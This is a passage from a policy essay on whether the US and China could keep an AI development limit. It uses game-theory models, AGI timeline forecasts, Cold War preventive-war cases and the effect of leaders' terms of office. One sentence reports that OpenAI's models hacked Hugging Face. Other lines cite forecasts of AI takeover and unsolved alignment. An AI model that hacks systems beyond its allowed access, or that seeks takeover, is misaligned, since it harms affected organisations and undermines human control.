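If a government is unsure which forecast is right, its estimate of the hazard falls as time passes without AGI. Suppose it gives equal weight to hazards of 0.6 and 0.03. Its estimate today is the average, 0.32. After two years without AGI, the faster forecast looks less likely, and the weighted average drops to 0.17. After five years, it is 0.06. Each year without AGI would therefore make restraint easier, provided the government saw no signs that AGI was approaching.

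In practice, other signs arrive constantly, and forecasters respond to them. Hassabis predicted in June that artificial general intelligence was three to five years away, then shortened this to two to three years in October, according to the Shanghai news outlet 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). In the first quarter of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). This change raised the implied hazard from about 0.18 to 0.31 a year. An agreement that looked stable when two governments signed it could therefore look unstable three months later, even if neither had done anything.

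### What do Washington and Beijing believe?

AI companies' forecasts do not show what governments expect. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic told the UN Security Council that AI threatened global security and asked for shared rules. The next morning Trump wrote that he wanted to leave "super intelligence" "exactly where it is" (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). He added that this was China's position too. His wording is not evidence that he thinks superintelligence is near, because his administration uses the term for AI in general.

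Neither Trump nor Xi has publicly said when he expects AGI. Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. A leader could take that position whether he thought AGI was decades away or thought it was close and expected to win. Xi said at the White House that AI should always remain under human control, which is also compatible with almost any timeline.

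Official plans focus more on spreading AI than on reaching AGI. The White House's *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* (2025) calls for more data centres, wider adoption and exports of American AI to allies. It also endorses open-weight models. A government that thought the next few models might bring a decisive advantage would have little reason to encourage companies to publish them. China's "AI Plus" plan, which the State Council issued in August 2025, sets targets for ordinary AI with years of benefits ahead, with adoption of AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

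China's diplomacy also emphasizes sharing AI. In July 2026, China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, presenting it to developing nations as a way to share the technology. But Xi also pressed Washington to loosen its controls on advanced chips, which would help China both deploy existing systems and train stronger ones. A race to spread AI and a race to AGI need much of the same hardware, so observers cannot tell from a government's chip purchases which race it thinks it is in.

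Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might choose to be a "fast follower", letting the Americans reach AGI first in the belief that China would put the technology to better use. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by an American company. He offers these as possibilities, not as findings about Chinese policy. If Chinese leaders do think this way, Beijing would gain little by cheating on a cap to be first. It might still dislike the cap, because it would slow the American progress that China planned to follow.

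Concern about catastrophe put AI at the top of the September summit's agenda, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. But a government could want these warnings without expecting AGI soon, because today's AI can already cause such incidents. Roytburg mentions that OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face that summer.

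The public record therefore fits the view that both governments want more and better AI, worry about accidents and have not organised their policies around an AGI deadline. Their intelligence agencies may have told them something different in private. If both regard AI mainly as a technology to spread, they assume a much lower hazard than Silicon Valley does.

### Less to lose, less time to prepare

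Suppose Washington assumed a hazard of 0.6 a year while Beijing stayed at 0.03, and a breach would go unanswered for 14 months. With impatience at 5% a year, the American δ would be 0.47 and the Chinese δ 0.91. With the usual payoffs, only Washington would break the limit. If Beijing understood the American forecast, it would expect the breach and might race first.

Short timelines can also make a limit seem urgent. Lifland and colleagues argue that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, meaning to make it reliably pursue the goals they intend. They want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. They also warn that China could probably steal the training method, and perhaps the model itself. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months and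 has also called for a pause.

Short AI timelines make a future disaster count for more today, but they do the same for victory. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a disaster in 2050 counts for about a third as much as the same disaster next year. If victory and disaster would arrive at the same time, discounting reduces both by the same proportion, so the chance of disaster needed to justify a pause stays the same. A short timeline favours restraint mainly because it leaves less time for safety research, which makes disaster more likely.

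Short timelines also leave less time to negotiate. The United States and the Soviet Union took eight years to get from their first test-ban talks in 1955 to the partial ban of 1963. At a hazard of 0.6, AGI would have a 99% chance of arriving before negotiations of that length finished, compared with 21% at a hazard of 0.03. Governments convinced that AGI was close would have the strongest motive to agree on something simple, but they would also be the least likely to work out how to verify it in time.

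### Is a long approach more dangerous than a fast one?

Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger lies in an ambiguous period before AGI that she expects to last 15 to 30 years. During this period, states will not know what their rivals can do or where their limits lie, and will tend to assume the worst. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when similar uncertainty led the United States and the Soviet Union into crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AGI might then reduce the danger by helping governments simulate a crisis and foresee how a rival would read their actions.

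A simple calculation shows the strength of her argument. If the risk of a serious US–China conflict is 2% in each ambiguous year, the cumulative risk is 45% over 30 such years but less than 10% over five. Reaching AGI in five years rather than 30 would be safer if the faster race did not push the annual risk above about 11% and AGI did end the ambiguity.

Miles Brundage, formerly a policy researcher at OpenAI, thinks speed itself raises the risk. Developers racing to be first cut corners on safety, and he notes that external tests of new models now last days or weeks, whereas companies once held models back for many months. If militaries also hand decisions to fast automated systems, these could escalate a clash before any leader understood it, which he calls a "flash war". Cold War strategists had years to develop the idea of mutual deterrence and the diplomacy around it. Brundage expects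 almost every valuable computer task to be automated by the end of 2027, which would leave no comparable time to adjust.

Kreps favours speed combined with openness. Her argument assumes that governments can see published test results, computing capacity and other signs of a rival's progress. She admits that a state which opens up while its rival hides may fall behind, so transparency has its own prisoner's dilemma. A race gives both sides more reason to hide, which makes her combination difficult to achieve. Her case against ambiguity could equally support slower development under inspection. It is a stronger argument against a limit that nobody can verify, which would prolong the period of uncertainty without reducing the uncertainty.

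Mueller argues that leaders' expectations about AGI matter more to deterrence than how fast it actually develops. A disarming first strike may be technically impossible, as Fearon argues, but a government that thought its rival would soon be capable of one might still attack first. The discount factor, δ, also depends on expectations. If Washington wrongly believes that AGI will arrive next year, its δ falls as far as it would if the belief were correct.

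Each state's beliefs about the other's forecast matter too. Beijing might think AGI is 20 years away and still race because it thinks Washington expects AGI within a year. Correcting Washington's forecast would not help unless Beijing knew about the correction. The two governments therefore have a practical reason to discuss what they expect from AI and what evidence would change their minds, as well as what they would do in an accident.

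### Can slowing down lengthen the horizon?

The forecasts by Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so the hazard depends partly on whether people choose to slow AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up.

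On 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is 12% to 23% of such a lead.

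The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new model to develop its successors, would postpone these capabilities for longer. Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day period, and Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days.

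The table applies these estimates to the AI Futures Project's forecast for AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks. It uses the middle of the forecast's range, a 50% chance that such AI arrives before 2028.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Hazard per year | Longest tolerable lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.61 | 13 months |
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days | 0.60 | 13 months |
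| 14-day waiting period | 4 weeks | 0.57 | 13 months |
| 60–90-day waiting period | 3.5–5 months | 0.44–0.48 | 16–17 months |

The waiting-period estimates assume that companies follow the rule throughout the acceleration. The longer estimate also assumes, generously, that the rule applies to every small improvement from January 2027. Even then, the horizon grows by only a few months. A slowdown would have to push the even-odds date back by nearly six years to lower the hazard to 0.1 a year.

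No company or country could do that alone without giving up its lead. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so probably requires an international agreement. For two governments with short timelines, this is a circular problem, because they need a longer horizon to make a limit self-enforcing, but only a limit that both keep can lengthen their horizon. They would have to begin with trust, or with inspections fast enough to work at the present hazard rate.

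Amodei and Lifland disagree about who should move first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He supports coordination with China on safety but would keep the controls on chip exports. Lifland wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing. In the repeated game, Lifland's plan is an offer to cooperate first, backed by a threat to race. The United States would risk losing more of its lead the longer it took to detect that China had refused.

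## Did Cold War states act on closing windows?

If the United States expects its AI lead over China to shrink, it has a reason to use that lead while it lasts. Political scientists call such a temporary period of advantage a window of opportunity. A window of vulnerability is a period in which a state is dangerously exposed to its rival. Van Evera notes in *Causes of War* (1999) that a state can face both at once if it expects to fall from dominance to helplessness.

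In the four Cold War cases below, American or Soviet officials either proposed attacking before a window closed or feared that the other side would. None of the attacks happened, but the governments involved usually armed faster.

### Why decline can make attack rational

A state starts a preventive war because it expects to be weaker later. (In a pre-emptive attack, the state thinks its enemy is about to strike and wants to strike first.) Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), attributed preventive wars to the rising state's inability to commit to not demanding better terms once it is strong enough to do so. Tingley later tested this commitment problem in the laboratory.

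Suppose two states divide benefits worth 100 a year. The declining state has a 60% chance of winning a war this year, but only 20% from next year on. War destroys 20% of the benefits for good, and the winner takes the rest. Attacking now is therefore worth 48 a year to the declining state (60% of 80). To prevent the attack, the rising state can concede all 100 this year. But from next year, the rising state could expect 64 a year from fighting (80% of 80), so it will accept no less, and the declining state will get at most 36.

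At δ = 0.9, the declining state gets 480 in total by attacking now and at most 424 by waiting, so it attacks. At δ = 0.7, it gets 160 by attacking and could get 184 by waiting, so the two states can make a deal. As in the models of conflict as an investment, a longer horizon favours war.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a simple rule for very patient states. If s is the fall in the declining state's chance of winning and d is the share of the benefits that war destroys, attack is rational when:

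s(1−d) > d

If war destroys 20%, a fall of more than 25 percentage points is enough. If it destroys half or more, no fall is large enough. But this rule assumes that the declining state sets the terms of any deal and gives its rival only what the rival could get by fighting. In Fearon's model, the rising state sets the terms, so waiting is worse for the declining state. The table shows how patient the declining state must be to attack under each assumption, again assuming that its chance of winning falls from 60% to 20%.

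| Share destroyed by war | Declining state sets the terms | Rising state sets the terms |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Attacks if δ is above 0.81 | Attacks if δ is above 0.62 |
| 50% | Never attacks | Attacks if δ is above 0.78 |
| 95% | Never attacks | Attacks if δ is above 0.98 |

In this argument, as Fearon puts it, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. It need not expect a later attack, and neither side misjudges the other. Because of that fear, the rising state may gain by giving up some of its new strength. In classical European diplomacy, states that gained territory sometimes let others make compensating gains for this reason.

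### Do windows cause wars?

Van Evera thinks that windows are a potent cause of war and links them to nine major wars since 1756. They tempt a declining state to attack, and they also make it distrust agreements and rush its diplomacy. In 1941, Japan had a brief naval advantage over the United States in the Pacific, but an American embargo threatened to exhaust Japan's oil within two years. Admiral Osami Nagano argued for war that September because "we are getting weaker. By contrast, the enemy is getting stronger." Van Evera adds that large windows are rare but leaders often imagine them, and that imaginary ones are just as dangerous.

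According to Fearon, Jack Levy held in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987) that preventive motives are rarely enough to cause a war on their own. Richard Ned Lebow went further in *Windows of Opportunity: Do States Jump Through Them?* (1984), concluding that they seldom do. Germany's behaviour before the First World War gives some support to both sides of the question. In 1905 Russia had just lost a war to Japan and was in the middle of a revolution, so Germany could have attacked France with little to fear in the east. It held back, then went to war in 1914, when Russia was much stronger and German generals feared that it would soon be stronger still.

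The disagreement comes partly from which cases each side counts. Researchers who start with wars will find many leaders who gave preventive reasons for them, but will miss the windows that closed without a war. The Cold War is useful because declassified records include proposals for attacks that never took place.

### The American atomic monopoly, 1945–54

The United States was the only nuclear power until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, and it kept a large lead for years after that. The historian Marc Trachtenberg called this advantage a "wasting asset" in the title of a 1988–89 article on American strategy, and found that many officials took preventive war seriously. The historian Gian Gentile traces the idea of preventive war to military planning in 1945. He writes that leaders were often cryptic about it because striking first violated a powerful American ideal.

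The monopoly was also less useful than it looked. The United States had only nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948. According to David Holloway, a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, reported in May 1949 that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. By the time the United States had enough bombs to do far more damage, the Soviet Union also had atomic bombs.

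Paul Nitze of the State Department led the team that wrote NSC-68, a secret strategy paper, between February and April 1950. He thought war had become considerably more likely since the previous autumn, according to the chapter "NSC-68" in the biography *America's Cold Warrior*. His team expected the Soviet Union to have about 200 bombs by 1954, enough for a devastating surprise attack. The team considered starting a war before then, but recommended a rapid military build-up instead. It judged that bombing alone probably would not make Moscow surrender and that many Americans would find an unprovoked attack repugnant. After the Korean War began that June, President Truman adopted the build-up, and defence spending roughly tripled.

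Truman's government also disowned officials who publicly called for war. When Navy Secretary Francis Matthews did so in August 1950, the State Department repudiated his speech. A week later the Air Force suspended Major General Orvil Anderson, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week if ordered to.

Eisenhower reopened the question of preventive war in 1953. A presidential study group warned him that "time has been working against us" and proposed a more aggressive strategy, while admitting that it carried a substantial risk of general war. In a letter to Dulles that year, quoted by Powell, Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. If so, he wrote, the government would have to consider whether it had a duty to future generations to start the war at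 the best moment. But in June 1954 he asked senior officers what victory would mean if it left everything from the Elbe to Vladivostok in ruins and without a government. By the end of that year, his administration had formally rejected preventive war.

Trachtenberg argued that the shifting balance influenced American policy even though it did not lead to a preventive war. In 1950 and 1951 American officials avoided widening the Korean War partly because they felt unready for a general war. As the military build-up took effect, they became more willing to escalate, and by 1953 they were planning to use nuclear weapons if the armistice talks failed.

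### China's nuclear programme, 1963–64

One of President Kennedy's advisers recalled that Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test would probably be the worst event of the 1960s. In *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, Burr and Richelson (2000) used declassified records to reconstruct how his administration and the next considered preventing a test.

Kennedy first hoped to act with the Soviet Union, which had fallen out with China and stopped helping its nuclear programme. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs listed options from propaganda and blockade to air strikes and a tactical nuclear weapon. They doubted that overt force was realistic, and thought Soviet cooperation could make the difference between escalation and a quick Chinese surrender. In July, Kennedy told his envoy Averell Harriman to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act or accept American action.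 Khrushchev was not interested and predicted that nuclear weapons would make China "more restrained".

American officials then looked for ways to act without Moscow. In September, Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed commando raids. Kennedy asked whether planes could carry 300 to 500 men to the nuclear site at Baotou without being shot down. He said he wanted no repeat of the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. By December the Joint Chiefs had a plan for conventional air strikes, but it required so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack as well.

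Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, made the case against attacking. In 1963 he argued that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power in Asia, because the United States could strike China but China could not strike back at American territory. In April 1964 he compared four ways to attack:

| Method | Main problem |
|---|---|
| American air strikes | They would take too many flights |
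| Taiwanese air strikes | Taiwan could not carry them out without obvious American help |
| Agents already in China | The United States had none to use |
| A 100-man Taiwanese sabotage team | It could badly damage a facility but not destroy it |

Johnson estimated that even a successful attack would gain only four or five years, and China would probably rebuild underground. The United States might not know about every site, and China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. Much of the world would also condemn an unprovoked attack.

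In September 1964, seven weeks before President Lyndon Johnson faced election, his senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation, and he accepted this. China tested the bomb on 16 October and promised the same day never to use nuclear weapons first.

The test showed that the United States knew little about China's bomb project. American analysts had assumed that China would build a plutonium bomb, but it used enriched uranium. They had also suspected that Baotou housed the plutonium reactor, but Baotou made fuel components and the reactor was still being built elsewhere. An attack aimed at plutonium production could have left much of the project intact.

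McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, later described the discussions of preventive action against China's nuclear programme as mere talk. Burr and Richelson's evidence contradicts this. Bundy had raised the programme with the Soviet ambassador, and military staff had prepared plans. Both administrations seriously considered preventive action but decided against it.

### The Soviet–Chinese crisis of 1969

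Five years later the Soviet Union considered the same target. By then China had a small arsenal but few means of hitting distant Soviet cities, and the Soviet advantage would shrink as China built longer-range missiles.

In March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on a disputed island in the Ussuri River, and the Soviet army retaliated. Another border clash followed in August. On 18 August Boris Davydov, a Soviet embassy official in Washington, asked an American diplomat over lunch how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear facilities. President Nixon had already told his National Security Council that a Chinese defeat would be against American interests, and the United States did not encourage the Soviet Union to attack.

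Arkady Shevchenko, a senior Soviet diplomat who later defected, wrote that Defence Minister Andrei Grechko favoured a massive nuclear attack on China. He wrote that Nikolai Ogarkov of the General Staff objected that a small strike would not disable so large a country, and that the Soviet Union could end up in an endless war. Shevchenko's account is second-hand, so it is weaker evidence than the American files on 1964.

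The Soviet leadership never ordered a strike. On 11 September Premier Alexei Kosygin met his Chinese counterpart, Zhou Enlai, at Beijing airport, and border talks began on 20 October. Historians still disagree about whether Moscow seriously considered attacking or only hinted at it to force China to negotiate. The hints frightened Chinese leaders enough that they left Beijing before the talks. The Soviet Union kept adding divisions along the border for years after the talks began.

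### The American "window of vulnerability" around 1980

In the fourth case, Americans feared that the Soviet Union had the window of opportunity. By the late 1970s, new Soviet missiles carried several warheads each. Nitze and other members of the Committee on the Present Danger, a pressure group founded in 1976, argued that these warheads could soon destroy nearly all of the roughly 1,000 American missiles in underground silos. Most of the surviving American weapons would be on submarines and bombers. The submarines' missiles were too inaccurate to destroy Soviet silos, so the president might have to choose between giving in and attacking Soviet cities, which would bring retaliation against American ones.

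Ronald Reagan campaigned in 1980 on the vulnerability of American missile silos, and expanded the build-up of missiles and bombers once in office. In 1983 a commission led by Brent Scowcroft concluded that the country's submarines and bombers made the silos' vulnerability less urgent. It recommended putting 100 new MX missiles into existing silos, the kind that had been considered too vulnerable.

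The Soviet Union never tried to exploit the supposed window. Pavel Podvig, who studied Soviet documents for *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), found that Soviet missiles were less accurate than American intelligence had believed and could not have carried out the feared attack. This case therefore cannot show how a state behaves when it has a real window. It supports Van Evera's point that imaginary windows influence policy, since fear of this one helped justify expensive weapons.

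### What held governments back?

In all three cases in which officials considered attacking, they were unsure an attack would succeed and feared retaliation. As one obstacle faded, the other tended to take its place. The United States could do little damage while it had few bombs, and by the time it had many, the Soviet Union could hit back. China could have rebuilt from any facilities that survived an attack, and its huge population made a land war unattractive to Moscow.

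Other countries also affected these decisions. The United States in 1963 and the Soviet Union in 1969 each sounded out the other about acting against China, and neither got the answer it wanted. If the United States had launched a preventive war on the Soviet Union, the Soviet army could easily have reached Western Europe.

It is harder to judge how much moral objections mattered. They appear repeatedly in the American records, but nearly always alongside practical ones, so nobody can tell whether they alone would have prevented a war that looked easy to win. Shevchenko reported only practical objections in Moscow.

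Leaders may also hold back because the danger seems distant or doubtful. David Edelstein argued in *Over the Horizon* (2017) that leaders with short horizons tend to wait, because opposing a rising power requires sacrifices now against a future threat that may never materialise. They may even cooperate with the rising power because they benefit immediately. This reverses Axelrod's argument that a long shadow of the future favours cooperation, but it agrees with Fearon's model, in which only a sufficiently patient state attacks. Edelstein's argument fits Lyndon Johnson in the autumn of 1964 quite well. It fits Nitze less well, because he wanted to start preparing at once for a danger he placed four years away.

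Some officials thought that time was on their side. The diplomat George Kennan argued in 1947 that Soviet power might decay if the United States contained it patiently. On that view, the window was not closing. In the debate about China, Robert Johnson's study similarly reduced what the United States expected to lose by waiting.

Governments that decided against attack seldom chose agreement instead. *In Search of Superiority* (Njolstad, 1994) describes American nuclear policy throughout the Cold War as a continuous search for superiority. The 1963 test-ban treaty was a partial exception, but Kennedy had told his National Security Council that January that the main purpose of the negotiations was to halt or delay the Chinese bomb. He wanted an agreement with the Soviet Union partly to prolong America's window of advantage over China.

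### What carries over to AI?

In an AI race, a state could exploit its lead without attacking anyone. A government that wants to race does not need to know where its rival's data centres are or win another power's approval, and it would probably have fewer moral doubts about training a model than about starting a war. Its rival may retaliate only by racing too. Most of what prevented the Cold War attacks would therefore do little to prevent a state from breaching an AI limit. Arming faster, which states in these cases usually did instead of going to war, would itself be a breach.

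The American build-ups of the early 1950s and early 1980s broke no agreement that the United States valued highly, whereas a state in a working agreement to limit AI would risk losing the agreement's benefits by racing. The Cold War cases give good reason to doubt that a closing window will lead to attack, but they are weaker evidence that a state would abandon an agreement that benefited it.

As in the earlier models, the prospect of losing the agreement would not deter a state that expected to win a decisive advantage before its rival could respond. Fearon illustrates such a first-move advantage with two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a gunfight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back.

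A faster shift in power makes a peaceful deal harder to reach. In the earlier example, the declining state's chance of winning fell by 40 percentage points in one year. If it fell by ten points a year for four years, no year's fall would exceed the 25-point limit in Powell's rule. The declining state could then accept slightly worse terms each year instead of attacking. After its first nuclear test, the Soviet Union took years to build a force that could devastate the United States. If AI brought a comparable change within months, the two governments would have much less time to adjust their terms.

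Acting quickly also leaves less time to reconsider. Van Evera notes that during the first three days of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, most of Kennedy's advisers found the case for an air strike compelling. They worked out the alternative of a naval quarantine only on the fourth day. The debate over China's nuclear programme lasted more than three years, long enough for Robert Johnson to challenge the assumption that a Chinese bomb would be intolerable.

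AI progress may be harder to observe than a nuclear programme, which needs reactors or enrichment plants and eventually a test. Poor information made an attack on China less attractive, because the United States could not be sure of hitting the right targets. It might make racing more attractive, because racing does not require finding targets, and a government that cannot tell whether its rival is still holding back has more reason to press ahead.

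AI could still give a state a reason to attack. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum post, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and concludes that there is a significant risk of war before one state builds it. If China thought an American system would soon leave it defenceless, it would have the preventive motive Kennedy had in 1963, but its target would be a nuclear power. Sabotage would be less dangerous than open war, but it would have the weakness Robert Johnson identified in 1964, because a state that lost a data centre could build another and protect it better.

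Van Evera thinks states in such conditions can easily reach agreements only if the terms freeze their relative power, and that diplomacy can rarely control the forces that shift it. A cap on computing power might be an exception, because it would limit chips and large training runs, which are among the forces that would shift the balance. But whose window it closed would depend on its terms. If the United States and China had the same limit on model size, China could catch up, and the United States would lose its lead by complying. If each had to stay at its present level, the United States would keep its lead, and China would have to accept a permanent disadvantage.

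## Do leaders' terms and regime type set a state's horizon?

The models so far treat the United States and China as single players that make decisions forever. In practice, a president or party leader decides whether to keep an AI limit, and he may leave office long before a breach does most of its damage. Donald Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029, while Xi Jinping has no fixed departure date. But a leader's horizon can differ greatly from a state's, so Xi's open-ended tenure doesn't necessarily mean that China can plan further ahead.

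### What a leader loses after leaving office

Game theorists call the total payoff a player expects from later rounds its continuation value. A fixed term lowers this value for a leader who cares only about results while in office. Such a leader's final year is a known last round, so restraint can break down in that year and, because both sides anticipate this, in the years before it.

Few leaders are so narrow. Suppose a president in his last year gives his country's later payoffs a fraction w of the weight he would give them if he were staying. If he keeps the limit, his successor will keep it too with probability s. With the usual payoffs, a breach gains 2 now and loses 2 in every later round in which restraint would have survived. He therefore keeps the limit if:

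w × s × δ/(1−δ) ≥ 1

At δ = 0.8, a president will keep the limit only if the product of w and s is at least 0.25. A president who cares half as much about what happens after he leaves as about what happens during his term will keep the limit if his successor has at least a 50% chance of doing so. If the successor is certain to abandon it, even a president who cares fully about his country's future gains by cheating first.

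Parties and bureaucracies can raise both numbers. A president may want his party to win the next election, and a breach that turns out badly will hurt the party. Officials who run inspections or negotiate with the other side often serve under several presidents. Because their careers overlap, they never all face the same last round. But parties can also shorten the horizon. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* points out that America's ruling party also competes to keep the presidency every four years, which can favour decisions that harm the country later.

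### Punishing the leader instead of the country

Under grim trigger, a state punishes a country that cheats forever, whoever governs it. In *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments* (2000), McGillivray and Smith examined a threat aimed at the leader instead. If a leader cheats, the other state refuses to cooperate until that leader leaves power, then starts afresh with the successor. Citizens can therefore restore cooperation by replacing the leader.

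Suppose a leader values each round in office at V, on top of the country's payoffs. A breach brings T once, but the citizens then remove him and he loses V in every later round. He keeps restraint if:

δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−R+V)

With the usual payoffs and V = 10, the threshold is 0.17, compared with 0.5 under ordinary grim trigger. The threat gives a lower threshold than grim trigger whenever V exceeds R−P, which is 2 here.

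The citizens must also find it worthwhile to remove the leader. At δ = 0.8, restoring restraint is worth 8 to them, so they will remove him if their loss from doing so is no greater than that. The loss is small in an election, but overthrowing a dictator may mean civil war. If the loss is less than 2, voters would even be better off if their leader cheated and they then replaced him. He would lose his job even though they approved of the cheating, so he has good reason not to cheat.

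McGillivray and Smith find that this advantage disappears unless both leaders are accountable. If Chinese citizens cannot easily remove Xi, China's threshold stays at 0.5. Because restraint needs both states, aiming threats at individual leaders would then do no harm, but it would not make an AI limit possible where grim trigger had failed.

McGillivray and Smith give Jordan as an example of how a leader's departure can reset relations. Gulf states cut economic ties with Jordan after King Hussein failed to enforce sanctions on Iraq. When he died in February 1999, they quickly offered money and trade to his son Abdullah, although Jordan's policies had hardly changed. *The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation* (2005) extends the model to leaders who choose how much to cooperate and see each other's choices imperfectly. McGillivray and Smith published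 a book, *Punishing the Prince*, in 2008.

### Why a second term is different

The threat of removal has little effect on a president who has to leave office anyway. *Electoral Incentives, Term Limits, and the Sustainability of Peace* (Conconi, Sahuguet and Zanardi, 2017) models war and peace as a repeated prisoner's dilemma between leaders who enjoy holding office and still care about their countries after leaving it. Voters tend to re-elect leaders who keep the peace and dismiss those who break it.

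The table applies their reasoning to the usual payoffs. It assumes that a term in office is worth 4 to a leader and that voters always re-elect a leader who maintains restraint and always dismiss one who cheats.

| Leader | Smallest δ that sustains restraint |
|---|---|
| Autocrat who cannot lose office | 0.5 |
| Elected, with no term limit | 0.25 |
| Elected, in the first of two terms | 0.29 |
| Elected, in the last term | 0.5 |

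The paper's formula for a first term discounts the second term twice, which would raise 0.29 to 0.40. The last-term president and the autocrat have the same threshold because neither can change his time in office by cheating. This holds only if the president cares as much about his country after he leaves office as before. If, in his final round, he gave later payoffs half the weight, his threshold would be 0.67 even with a successor certain to keep the limit.

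A limited term therefore does not in itself make cooperation harder. In *Policymakers' horizon and the sustainability of international cooperation*, Conconi and Sahuguet (2009) showed that leaders with finite but renewable terms can sustain cooperation more easily than leaders who stay in office forever, because they could lose an election. In an earlier version, *Re-election Incentives and the Sustainability of International Cooperation*, they concluded that full cooperation requires leaders who can be re-elected. But in the 2009 model they also identified a case in which term limits help. When voters judge mainly by recent events, two leaders may collude to get each other re-elected at the expense of efficient cooperation between their countries, and a term limit removes their reason to do so.

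These models fit AI only if voters would punish a breach. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites polling in which roughly 64% of Americans think nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But voters cannot punish a training run they never hear about, and they might reward a president whose breach produced a lead. Conconi and colleagues also tested a version of their model in which a successful attack gives a leader an electoral boost. Cooperation became harder, though the later political costs of conflict could still deter the leader.

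### What a rival does not know about a new leader

A new leader may give rival states a fresh start, but he also brings uncertainty. In Wolford's *The Turnover Trap* (2007), a state's successive leaders may differ in their resolve, meaning their willingness to fight rather than concede, and only the leader knows his own resolve. His chance of losing office depends on how he bargains and how any conflict turns out.

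A rival may therefore press a new leader to find out whether he will back down. The leader has reason to act tough even if he is not, because a reputation for weakness would invite more demands. Both would rather avoid war, but each makes it more likely. Under an AI limit, a rival might test a new president by building a suspiciously large data centre or turning away an inspector. A president who would otherwise have asked for an explanation might instead threaten to leave the agreement.

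*Same as the Old Boss?* (Wu, Licht and Wolford, 2021) studied disputes between strategic rivals from 1918 to 2007 and found that escalation became less likely as leaders spent longer in office. According to Binghamton University's *Turnover test*, disputes were more likely to escalate under a new democratic leader from a different party than the predecessor, and under a new autocrat closely tied to the old regime.

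The difference comes from how secure the new leader is. An elected president usually has a full term ahead, so a rival benefits from learning what he is like, and if he comes from the other party, his predecessor's record reveals little about him. An autocrat who has just seized power may be too busy with enemies at home, or may soon fall. An heir to a stable autocracy will probably last, and unlike a democratic heir, he need not serve the same constituencies as his predecessor.

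### Where the evidence conflicts

Researchers disagree about whether democracies cooperate better than autocracies, but their findings give little reason to expect a democracy and an autocracy to cooperate easily. Leeds (1999), in *Domestic Political Institutions, Credible Commitments, and International Cooperation*, argued that institutions affect a leader's ability to make credible commitments, accept the consequences of failure and adjust when circumstances change. Events data from the Conflict and Peace Data Bank supported her prediction that two democracies, or two autocracies, cooperate more readily than a mixed pair. *Free to Trade* (2000) found that mixed pairs had higher trade barriers than democratic pairs from 1960 to 1990, while autocratic pairs did not differ from democratic ones.

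Conconi and colleagues found no such advantage for autocratic pairs. In their 2014 study of 177 countries since 1816, democracies whose leaders could be re-elected were less likely to fight each other than autocratic or mixed pairs. This difference disappeared when at least one of the two democratic leaders faced a binding term limit. Under two-term limits, conflicts were more likely in the second term than in the first. The studies may disagree partly because they measure different things, since two autocracies could trade and exchange visits more easily than a mixed pair and still be just as likely to fight.

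In *Election Cycles and War* (1991), Kurt Taylor Gaubatz found that democracies tended to start conflicts early in the electoral cycle. This could be because the next election is still far away, as in Conconi and colleagues' model, or because rivals are testing an unfamiliar leader, as in Wolford's. Second terms help to distinguish the two explanations, because by then rivals know the president well but the public can no longer vote him out. The finding that second terms are more dangerous supports the electoral explanation, while the finding that escalation declines with time in office supports Wolford's. The studies cover different pairs of states, so both mechanisms may be at work.

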